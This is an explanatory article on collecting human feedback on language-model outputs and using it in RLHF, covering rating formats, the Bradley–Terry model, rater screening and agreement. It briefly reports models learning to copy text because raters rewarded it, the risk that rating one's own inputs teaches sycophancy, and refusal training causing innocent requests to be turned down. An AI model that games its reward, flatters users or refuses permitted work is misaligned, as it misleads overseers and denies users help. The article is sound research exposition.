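# Human feedback on prompts and model outputs, and its use in RLHF

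## Human feedback on model outputs and what it is used for

In work on language models, human feedback means people's judgments of text a model has written. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarize articles or hold a conversation. The text it receives is its prompt, and the text it writes in reply is its output. A rater is a person who judges outputs, such as a crowd worker, a contractor, an expert in the subject or the developer. A rating is a judgment of one output on its own, either as good or bad or on a scale from 1 to 5. A comparison is a judgment of which of two or more outputs to the same prompt is best.

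Developers use these judgments to choose between prompts and to train the model itself, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, this way in 2022, and early versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 went through several rounds of RLHF.

### Why developers ask people

A program can check some outputs without a human rater, such as the answer to a sum or a text that must meet a formal constraint. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, gives the example of a goldfish poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. That check doesn't show whether the poem is good, and evaluating most of what people ask language models for is more like judging the poem's quality than checking its first letters.

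Researchers have tried using formulas as stand-ins for human judgment. The usual one for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) cites earlier findings that ROUGE tracks human opinion poorly, and reports that raters preferred summaries from models trained on human comparisons to summaries optimized for ROUGE. Training a model only to imitate human writing has a related weakness. The standard training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, because both depart from the text the model should have predicted.

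People can often tell better text from worse without being able to write the better text themselves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer takes as much knowledge as giving it. For these, the paper proposes asking for an explanation along with the answer, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. That helps only as far as the rater can follow the explanation. The claim that evaluation is easier is still only an assumption, and Lambert likewise presents the ease of telling good answers from bad ones as a core intuition about why the data works so well.

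Suppose a company that rents out apartments runs an assistant on its website. The developer has written two candidate prompts, which here means the standing instructions the model receives before each customer's message. Prompt A asks for warm, helpful answers about the apartments. Prompt B adds today's date and a rule that the assistant must repeat every appointment back as a calendar date. On Monday 5 October, a customer asks to see the two-bedroom apartment two weeks from Thursday. Under prompt A, the model writes a friendly paragraph about the apartment and offers Thursday 15 October, which is a week too early. Under prompt B, it offers Thursday 22 October in one flat sentence. A program could catch the wrong date if someone had foreseen the problem and written a test for it. There is no formula for judging whether the flat sentence puts customers off, or whether the assistant should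 have passed this customer to a member of staff, but a person who reads the two replies can form a view in seconds.

Real leasing assistants fail in this way. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes one from Nurture Boss, whose team read dozens of conversations and wrote free-form notes on what went wrong. The notes showed that the assistant mishandled 66% of requests with dates like "two weeks from now". The team sorted the date failures into types, built tests for them, and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. Husain does not say whether the gain came from a new prompt or another software change, so the case is evidence for reading conversations but not for any particular fix. It also suggests having people find a fault and a program count it from then on.

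### Changing the prompt or changing the model

The leasing developer can act on a judgment the same afternoon, by deploying prompt B or by writing a prompt C that keeps the date rule and brings back the warm tone. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes. Many developers can change only the prompt, because they reach the model only through a paid interface. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, built a method for this situation. It shows a user the outputs from two prompts, records which output the user prefers, and uses the preferences so far to pick the next pair of prompts.

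Feedback can also be used to change the model's weights. Judgments on outputs for thousands of different inputs become training data, and the trained model behaves differently under every prompt and for every user. This requires access to the weights and far more data than revising a prompt does, and restoring an earlier prompt does not undo it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares using human feedback to choose a prompt with using it to train a model. The team started from GPT-3, which could continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's request so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. They chose between the candidates using a scoring model trained on human comparisons, so human feedback shaped the choice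 indirectly. The team also trained GPT-3 on human feedback directly, producing InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the chosen prompt 71% of the time. The prompt closed part of the gap, but training improved the outputs a good deal more. It is unclear how far this result applies to current models, which are already trained to follow instructions, so a prompt has much less to make up for than it did with GPT-3.

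Feedback can also be used in other ways that don't change the model's weights. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) describes a system that stores people's comments on earlier answers and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a similar question arrives. On questions from the system's own custom domain, the search found a relevant comment nearly every time, but the model used it in only 61% of its answers. Feedback can also help a model repair a single output, though the gain was modest in one test in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). When revising flawed answers, the model fixed the problem in 54.7% of cases with a user's feedback and 48.5% without it.

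Research on human feedback has concentrated on its use in training. *Feedback by Design* (2026) criticizes machine-learning work for treating feedback mainly as a training signal to extract from chat logs, and for seldom asking why users give so little of it in usable form. The paper distinguishes feedback, which evaluates an answer after the model gives it, from prompts, which users write beforehand to prevent errors.

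### How RLHF works and where it came from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself toward whatever earns a higher reward. The rule it follows in choosing what to do is its policy. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, and the reward comes from a second model trained on human judgments. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, people first write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample inputs, and the language model learns to imitate them. Raters then compare several outputs for the same input. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score meant to predict what raters would prefer. In the last stage, called optimization, the policy answers new inputs, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to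 raise the scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The InstructGPT data included about 13,000 inputs for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for optimization. The optimization inputs had no human labels.

The reward model saves human labor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari video games, where a program may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to score. Raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the one they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a researcher's time. A good backflip is hard to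 define as a reward or demonstrate with a robot's joints, but it is easy to recognize. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. With human raters, the program never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on human demonstrations as well as comparisons. These agents outperformed pure imitation in seven of nine games. Combining demonstrations with comparisons later became standard for language models.

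A year later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to language. Raters picked the best of four outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 of these choices were enough for raters to prefer the trained model to the original 86% of the time. Summarization used 60,000 choices and went less well. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. This was not quite what the researchers wanted, but they had told raters to penalize inaccuracy and had said nothing against copying. Some raters seem to have looked for copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, so the models learned to copy.

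Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and supervised the raters much more closely. They measured each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred its summary to the one written by the original Reddit poster. A model with 1.3 billion weights reached 61% after training on feedback, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries reached 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage. Correcting for length lowered their win rate by about five percentage points.

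InstructGPT extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. Its main result, again about size, was that raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. How companies use the method today is harder to establish. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He adds that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

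### From comparisons to scores

A comparison says only that one output beat another. To rank prompts or train a reward model, developers need numbers, and the usual way to get them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score s and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

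If the two leasing replies have equal scores, the gap is 0 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the reply from prompt B scores one point higher, raters should prefer it with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores have meaning. Scores of 2 and 3 express the same preference between two replies as scores of 102 and 103, and a score of 3 by itself does not show how good a reply is. Developers therefore have to set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. A high score also does not mean that an output is correct. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives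 shown, all of which may be wrong.

The same formula applies to both uses of feedback. A reward model scores an output for a particular input. Lin and colleagues score the prompt instead, and use the noise term to account for variation in both the prompt's outputs and people's choices.

The formula assumes that a single hidden score per output explains all the comparisons, which lets it predict preferences between pairs that nobody has compared. For example, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a prompt 71% of the time. If each model is treated as having a single score, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. The gap between GPT-3 with and without its prompt should then be about 0.8, and raters should prefer the prompted version roughly 70% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this assumption. A rater might prefer reply A to reply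 B for its tone, B to C for its correct date, and C to A for its brevity, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. A single score can also hide disagreement between raters. If half of them love the warm reply and half love the short one, the formula gives the two equal scores, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

The other assumption is that the chance of a rater going against the scores depends only on the gap between them and shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people misclick or lose concentration even when the choice is obvious. They assumed instead that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the probability of choosing the higher-scored option never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

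| Score gap | Bradley–Terry | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

Experiments do not always test these assumptions. When Lin and colleagues tried their method on 30 instruction-writing tasks, they simulated the user. They used each prompt's accuracy, a number between 0 and 1, as its hidden score and generated preferences from these scores with the assumed formula. Because two scores could differ by at most 1, the simulated user chose a perfect prompt over a useless one at most 73% of the time. Finding good prompts from such noisy feedback is a real achievement for the search method, but the experiment did not test whether users' errors follow the assumed form, because the formula generated them.

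## Designing the rating task

The format of the question limits what a developer can learn from the answers. If a rater only picks the better of the leasing assistant's two replies, the developer can't tell whether either was good enough to send. Scoring each reply separately can show that, but it doesn't show which one the rater prefers when both get 4 out of 5. The instructions, the choice of inputs and the layout of the screen also matter.

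### What each format records

| Format | What the rater sees and does | What the developer gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad | One output; passes or fails it | The share of acceptable outputs | How good or bad each one is |
| 1-to-5 rating | One output; gives it a number | An average level of quality | A shared scale, since one rater's 3 is another's 4 |
| Two-way choice | Two outputs; picks the better | The direction of the preference | The size of the gap, and whether either output is good |
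| Graded preference | Two outputs; marks how much better one is | Direction and strength | Whether either output is good |
| Ranking | K outputs; orders them from best to worst | K(K−1)/2 pairs | The gaps between ranks, and the overall level |
| Best-worst scaling | For example, four outputs; picks the best and the worst | Five of the six possible pairs | The order of the middle two, and the overall level |
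| Error spans | One or more outputs; highlights each fault and its severity | Where the faults are and how serious | Merits, and faults with no location, such as a cold tone |
| Written critique | One or more outputs; comments freely | Reasons, including unforeseen problems | Numbers, until someone sorts the comments |
| Rubric | One or more outputs; scores each criterion separately | A profile of strengths and weaknesses | How much each criterion should count |

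A rating scale works only to the extent that raters interpret its points the same way. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to make professional translators' scores more consistent by describing each band of a scale from 0% to 100%. A translation between 45% and 60%, for example, conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. They also rewrote the guidelines, added a tutorial and limited scores to steps of 5%. In a small trial, the average difference between two translators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, while the time per passage rose from 151 seconds to 167. The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much the descriptions contributed.

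Graded preference scales differ mainly in whether they have a midpoint. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early RLHF work that has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one output. The strength of a preference carries information, but developers often discard it by reducing each answer to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same output in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called it much better (74%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). The sample is small, but recording only the preferred output would hide this difference in consistency.

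If the scale allows ties, the developer needs a rule for handling them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover dropped ties before training a reward model because their training formula required a winner. *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing AI agents, counts a tie as half a win for each side. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains that on public sites where users vote between two anonymous models, a draw moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. Dropping ties discards evidence that two outputs are close, which the other two rules keep.

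Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to speed up the collection of comparisons for InstructGPT. Raters first scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. They then ranked all four to nine outputs for that input, and were encouraged to record ties when two seemed equally good. A ranking of four outputs yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, all from one reading of the input. But a rater who misunderstands the input gets many of these pairs wrong together, so they are not independent judgments. A ranking also cannot record a cycle of preferences, even if the rater would have produced one when choosing pair by pair. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) used the slower pairwise method for reports that combine a chart with a written insight. Raters saw every possible pair separately, which would take 36 screens for nine reports, and the researchers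 ranked the reports by counting wins.

The same raters also used sliders to score seven qualities, including trustworthiness, unexpectedness and usefulness for action. A rubric like this can show why one report won, and developers now give rubrics to LLM judges as well. Its usefulness depends on its criteria. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with questions about what a rater can see in the text, such as sexual content, violent content or the denigration of a protected group.

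### Experiments comparing the formats

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tested six human evaluation methods at Fraunhofer IIS in Germany. Twenty people judged eight short texts, two from each of four language models. Five people rated each text from 1 to 5, five said whether it met each criterion (yes, no or don't know), five compared every pair, and five picked the best and worst from sets of four. All twenty could also write comments, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. The team used the results to estimate how many people each format would need to tell the four models apart, at a pay rate of €12 an hour.

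| Format | Average time per person | People needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-to-5 rating | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Yes/no on each criterion | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Two-way choice | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

Ratings don't always save as much work as they did in this study. The team's design required comparisons of all 28 possible pairs of the eight texts, while people giving ratings had only eight texts to get through. A screen took about 2.2 minutes for a comparison and about 3.3 minutes for a set of ratings. A developer who compares two prompts needs only one pair per input and would avoid most of the extra work. The estimates of how many people each format needs also rest on only five people per format, which the researchers consider too few for meaningful comparisons between the models.

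All four formats put GPT-4 first and Mistral-7B last. Two-way choice placed Luminous Base second, and the other three formats placed Llama 2 second. To see which format was most accurate, the team compared the results with each text's similarity to a reference answer, and all four matched it well overall. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the team had used the same similarity score to select the bad texts.

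The comments were also useful, but people seldom wrote any in the comment box until a researcher reminded them. They spoke readily during the task and in the interviews. Popp and colleagues therefore recommend combining 1-to-5 ratings with a supervised session in which raters talk about their judgments. This is hard to do with hundreds of raters, but a developer could do it with five before launching a larger study.

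Other experiments comparing ratings with pairwise choices controlled more variables. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each type of painting. Each expert rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs of them, with ties allowed, on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. The experts' orderings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from ratings (0.697), on a measure where 1 means identical orderings. Comparisons had this advantage in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

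Comparisons still didn't give Zhao and colleagues a usable scale, so they took the order from comparisons and the scale from a smaller set of ratings. They converted the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 by two statistical methods, using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. With these fixed points, the two methods gave nearly identical scores, differing by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.282 without them. The same approach could work for model outputs, although taste in paintings is very different from the accuracy of a leasing assistant.

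Translation research is closer to that case, because a translation can be plainly wrong. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two on a five-point scale without marking errors. The table shows how much the translators agreed beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and then how consistently they marked an error that appeared in both translations.

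| | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked consistently, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |

Seeing two translations at once clearly helped translators treat the same error the same way. Simply choosing the better translation, without marking errors, hardly improved agreement. Its main advantage was cost, which the researchers estimate was about a third lower than for marking errors in single translations. The translators marked the single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

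Zouhar and colleagues tested how many outputs to show on a screen at once. Professional translators scored and marked errors in Japanese translations from nine systems and one human, seeing one to four at a time. Moving from one translation to three cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and brought different translators' scores closer together. Showing four was slower than showing three. With three on screen, the translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%, so part of the time saved may come from less thorough reading. Scores also rose, with the weakest system averaging 58.0 when its translations appeared alone and 64.5 when they appeared with two others. Scores from before and after a mid-project layout change are therefore not comparable.

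The feedback format can change which model wins. In Bansal and colleagues' 2023 study, people rated answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, from 1 to 7, and in a separate task chose between pairs of the same answers. The ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. This count is strict because it treats equal ratings as a disagreement whenever people chose a winner, and people gave many answers the top score. The researchers then built two systems that produced several answers and used a reward model to pick one. One reward model was trained on ratings and the other on comparisons. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained system beat the original model by 11.2 points of win rate and the rating-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained system led by 4 points and the rating-trained system by 5. Testing a model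 in the same format that produced its training data can therefore make it look better. The training labels came from GPT-3.5, so the experiment shows this for human testing but not for human training data.

Comparison produced less agreement than pass/fail rating in a study of AI-generated video. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five raters either pass or fail single videos on defined faults, such as deformed figures or impossible physics, or choose the better of two videos. Raters agreed 77.3% of the time on pass/fail and 54.7% on comparisons, and the gap remained after correcting for chance agreement. The researchers attribute it to the many pairs that were about equally good, which left raters guessing, whereas a deformed figure can be spotted in a single video. They were arguing for pass/fail, but their explanation fits the other results. Comparison helps most when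 quality is a matter of degree and raters have no common standard, while pass/fail is better for a fault that is either present or absent, such as a wrong appointment date.

LLM judges show a similar trade-off. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores for single outputs tied in 59.8% of pairs, while its direct comparisons tied in 3.9%. But the comparisons can be less reliable. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that they changed more often than scores when researchers added distracting features such as an assertive tone. Song and colleagues' translators instead tied more often in plain choices than in error-based scores (19% against 7% for Chinese to English), because scores built from detailed error marks are rarely equal.

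### When both outputs are bad

Suppose the replies from prompts A and B both offer the leasing customer Thursday 15 October when the correct date is Thursday 22 October, and prompt A's reply is warmer. A rater who has to choose will probably pick the warmer reply, and the developer will record a win for prompt A. After a hundred such inputs, prompt A could have a high win rate even though none of its replies gave a correct date.

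Raters often reject both outputs when they have the option. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzes votes between chatbot answers, of which 17.0% were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. Forcing a choice would have turned more than a third of these votes into preferences that the voters did not express. CoArena keeps "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie when ranking the agents. This is reasonable because the rater has expressed no preference, but the ranking alone doesn't show that both outputs failed.

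*AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of models that generate video with sound, avoids the problem by using a different format for each quality. Raters compare two videos to decide which voice sounds more natural, but they rate the written text in each video separately as good, OK or poor, because if both videos were full of gibberish, a comparison would only show a tie. Raters can also be allowed to select every acceptable reply, including none. Two raters did this for 400 situations in *PairPref* (2026). Both found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, but at least one of them found none in 46, so raters also disagree about how good a reply must be to be acceptable. For the leasing assistant, the simplest fix is to ask which reply is better and, separately, whether each reply is good enough to send.

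### What the instructions have to settle

Each rater will decide alone any question the instructions leave open. Popp and colleagues' participants were unsure whether to judge how faithfully a text reproduced the source passage or how well it answered the question. Even with written definitions, they had trouble separating readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability. Nearly half found honesty hard to judge, partly because it depends on what the writer intended. Ouyang and colleagues avoided that difficulty by asking about truthfulness, which depends on whether the statements are accurate and not on what the model believes.

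Under the published instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT, raters look for outputs that are helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output does what the user meant, even if the request is badly worded. It is clear, doesn't ramble, and asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. A truthful output contains no invented details or false claims, and it corrects any false premise in the question. A harmless output does not cause physical, psychological or social harm, or damage property, institutions or the environment, so it contains no abusive language, bad real-world advice, or unrequested violent or sexual content.

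These aims can conflict, so the instructions explain how to weigh them. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness come before helpfulness. But a rater should prefer an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerns a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. If two outputs are about equally helpful but wrong or harmful in different ways, the rater should choose the one less likely to hurt the user, or mark a tie if this is unclear. For borderline cases, raters should ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

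Under these rules, the flat reply with the correct date beats the warm reply with the wrong one. An apartment viewing is low-stakes, but a date that is a week off is more than a slight inaccuracy, and the warm reply isn't much more helpful. If the warm reply's only error were a slightly wrong balcony size, the rules would leave more to the rater's judgment.

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation because, Ouyang and colleagues write, these were what they really cared about. Training the model on those priorities would have meant teaching it when to refuse a request, and they left those decisions for later. The right amount of refusal varies between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. InstructGPT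 did well in the evaluation even though its reward model had learned from judgments made to a different standard. We can't tell from the win rates how the model would have done if both sets of raters had followed the same order.

Instructions also change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs as they became clearer about what to measure and when raters found the instructions confusing. As a result, raters in different months may be answering slightly different questions. Developers can check for this later if they record which version of the instructions each rater followed for each judgment.

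### Inputs and presentation

Ratings measure a model's quality only on the kinds of input that raters saw. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparison inputs from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. They removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 inputs per user to keep a few heavy users from dominating, and tested the model on users whose inputs were not in the training data. Before there were any such customers, raters wrote the inputs themselves, basing some on uses that people had described when joining the waiting list. Because inputs written for InstructGPT might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, the team also ran a test on inputs that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar.

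Developers need to sample deliberately for rare problems. If one leasing message in twenty contains a phrase like "two weeks from Thursday", a random sample of 100 messages will contain about five, too few to compare how well two prompts handle dates. The developer can add more messages with such phrases and report their results separately, so that they don't distort the overall win rate.

The choice of outputs shown to raters can change which model ranks first. Popp and colleagues had each model write 20 texts and showed raters only the best and the worst. GPT-4 came first overall because its worst text was much better than the other models' worst texts. Another model's best text beat GPT-4's, so GPT-4 would have lost its lead if raters had seen only the best texts. Measuring the quality a user would typically get requires a random sample of each model's texts.

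Raters should not know where an output came from, since a developer who recognizes the new prompt's reply may favor it. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared AI answers with real posts from a discussion platform without knowing which was which. For each pair, they said which answer looked more like a real user's and, separately, which they would rather endorse. They could therefore prefer an answer even if it looked artificial. But both questions appeared on the same page, so looking for signs of AI may have influenced which answer they endorsed.

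The study also randomized the order of the answers for each item. If raters chose the left-hand reply 55% of the time when both were equally good, a prompt whose replies always appeared on the left would have a 55% win rate without being any better. Shuffling the order brings the average back to 50%, although it doesn't correct any single judgment. Bansal and colleagues also showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer changed. This works less well with people, who may remember the pair. Zouhar and colleagues, however, found that scores for translations differed very little by position on the screen.

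Smaller details of the interface can also affect ratings. In Popp and colleagues' study, people giving 1-to-5 ratings were frustrated at having to scroll between the text and the questions. Lambert notes that a very fast reply can make a model seem less intelligent, and that there is little research on such effects. A developer comparing two prompts can show both replies at the same speed.

### Conversations and the people who write them

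The person who wrote an input knows best what they wanted. InstructGPT's raters judged responses to other people's inputs, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have misread what some users intended. They told raters to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. However, people who rate responses to their own inputs may reward a model for agreeing with them, which would teach it sycophancy. Lambert attributes the question of whether different people should write the inputs and rate the responses to John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, and treats it as still open.

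Writing prompts and rating replies are hard to separate in a conversation. In Anthropic's early interface, a rater chatted with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes or rate the whole conversation. The rater has to see each reply before writing the next message, so the same person usually does both. The developer also has to keep a model running throughout, ideally the one in training or a closely related one.

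Usually the rater judges only the last reply in a conversation. If the rater judges every reply, the conversation continues from the preferred one, and the developer can use each turn as a separate training example. Lambert warns that this needs care to avoid biasing the data. One likely gap is that raters see few conversations in which the model has to recover from its own bad reply, because the conversation never continues from a reply they rejected. A rater who judges only the last reply may miss an earlier mistake, such as a wrong date in the leasing assistant's first message followed by a polite confirmation in its third. For a task like booking a viewing, the rater needs to read the whole conversation and check whether the customer ended up with the right appointment.

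## Selecting raters and measuring their agreement

Two raters can read the same instructions differently, and a tired rater may stop following them. Developers therefore test and train raters before the main work starts and keep checking their judgments throughout.

### Screening and training

Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. For the leasing assistant, the developer and someone from the leasing office could each judge thirty pairs of replies independently. If one of them rejects every reply without a calendar date and the other doesn't mind, the instructions need a rule about dates.

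The next step is to give candidates a screening test. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments as a standard for testing automatic judges. The researchers looked for raters on Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, and accepted only native English speakers with a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% from earlier jobs. Fifty candidates each judged ten pairs of outputs in which one was clearly better, and had to get at least nine right. The researchers recruited 16 of them. Someone picking at random would pass such a test about 1% of the time, while a rater who gets 90% of easy pairs right would pass 74% of the time. The test is good at removing people who guess, but it also rejects some competent raters and doesn't measure skill on close pairs.

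Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters for InstructGPT who would notice offensive or harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive material in a set of inputs and outputs and ranked several outputs for the same input, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The researchers also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech, because they wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographic. They used rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the final choice was subjective.

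The agreement figures show no benefit from this screening. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The comparison is loose because the researchers hired the second group for another purpose, to test whether people who hadn't produced InstructGPT's training data would like its outputs. Screening also selected raters who could spot sensitive content and who agreed with the researchers, and that doesn't necessarily make them agree with one another about a poem or a summary.

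Training seems to matter more. Stiennon and colleagues paid new raters to judge a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They then answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater on a video call. A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had less contact with their raters. They sent written instructions and about 100 example choices to Scale AI, a company that supplies raters. On Reddit summaries, those raters chose the same output out of four as the researchers only 46% of the time.

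Raters agree much more often after discussing their judgments. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons when they worked alone, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also let a confident rater sway the others. Developers who want to know how clear the task is should therefore measure agreement on items that raters judged alone.

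Trial rounds can also reveal faults in the instructions. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three experts judged each answer a model gave about an image. In early rounds, some experts marked answers down for debatable points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show it clearly. The researchers rewrote the instructions to count only major errors, including serious omissions, so that "this is a photo of a person" would fail as a detailed caption. The share of answers on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For choices between two answers, the rate at which the experts did not disagree rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Part of this gain came from narrowing the question, since experts who ignore debatable points have less to disagree about. Narrowing it was reasonable for a test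 of correctness, but it would be a loss if the developer cared about small faults.

### Checks during the work

During the main work, developers can mix in items with known answers, without telling raters which ones they are. For the leasing assistant, one item could pair a reply offering Thursday 22 October with a reply that is identical except that it gives the wrong date for Thursday. A rater who often misses these items isn't reading the dates. The answers must be indisputable, or developers will penalize raters for their opinions. Hidden items can therefore catch careless raters, but they can't identify those who are good at hard cases.

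Items without a known answer can be used to measure agreement if more than one person judges them. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single rater, but drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a common pool and showed raters where they had disagreed. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five raters each. Giving a rater the same item twice, some days apart, tests whether their judgment is stable.

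Standards can also drift over a long project as new raters join and experienced ones change their habits. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches comparisons between the same two sources, an early model and the original human summaries. A change in how often raters preferred one source would have meant that their standards were changing, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

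These checks record what raters choose but not how they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people on Prolific judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, with three people judging each pair. The researchers blurred the text until a rater moved the mouse over it, so they could record which words each rater read and for how long. Raters reread something in 54% of trials, most often the reply they ended up choosing. They were also more likely to skip the later parts of replies. If the leasing assistant gives the appointment date in its last sentence, some raters may miss it.

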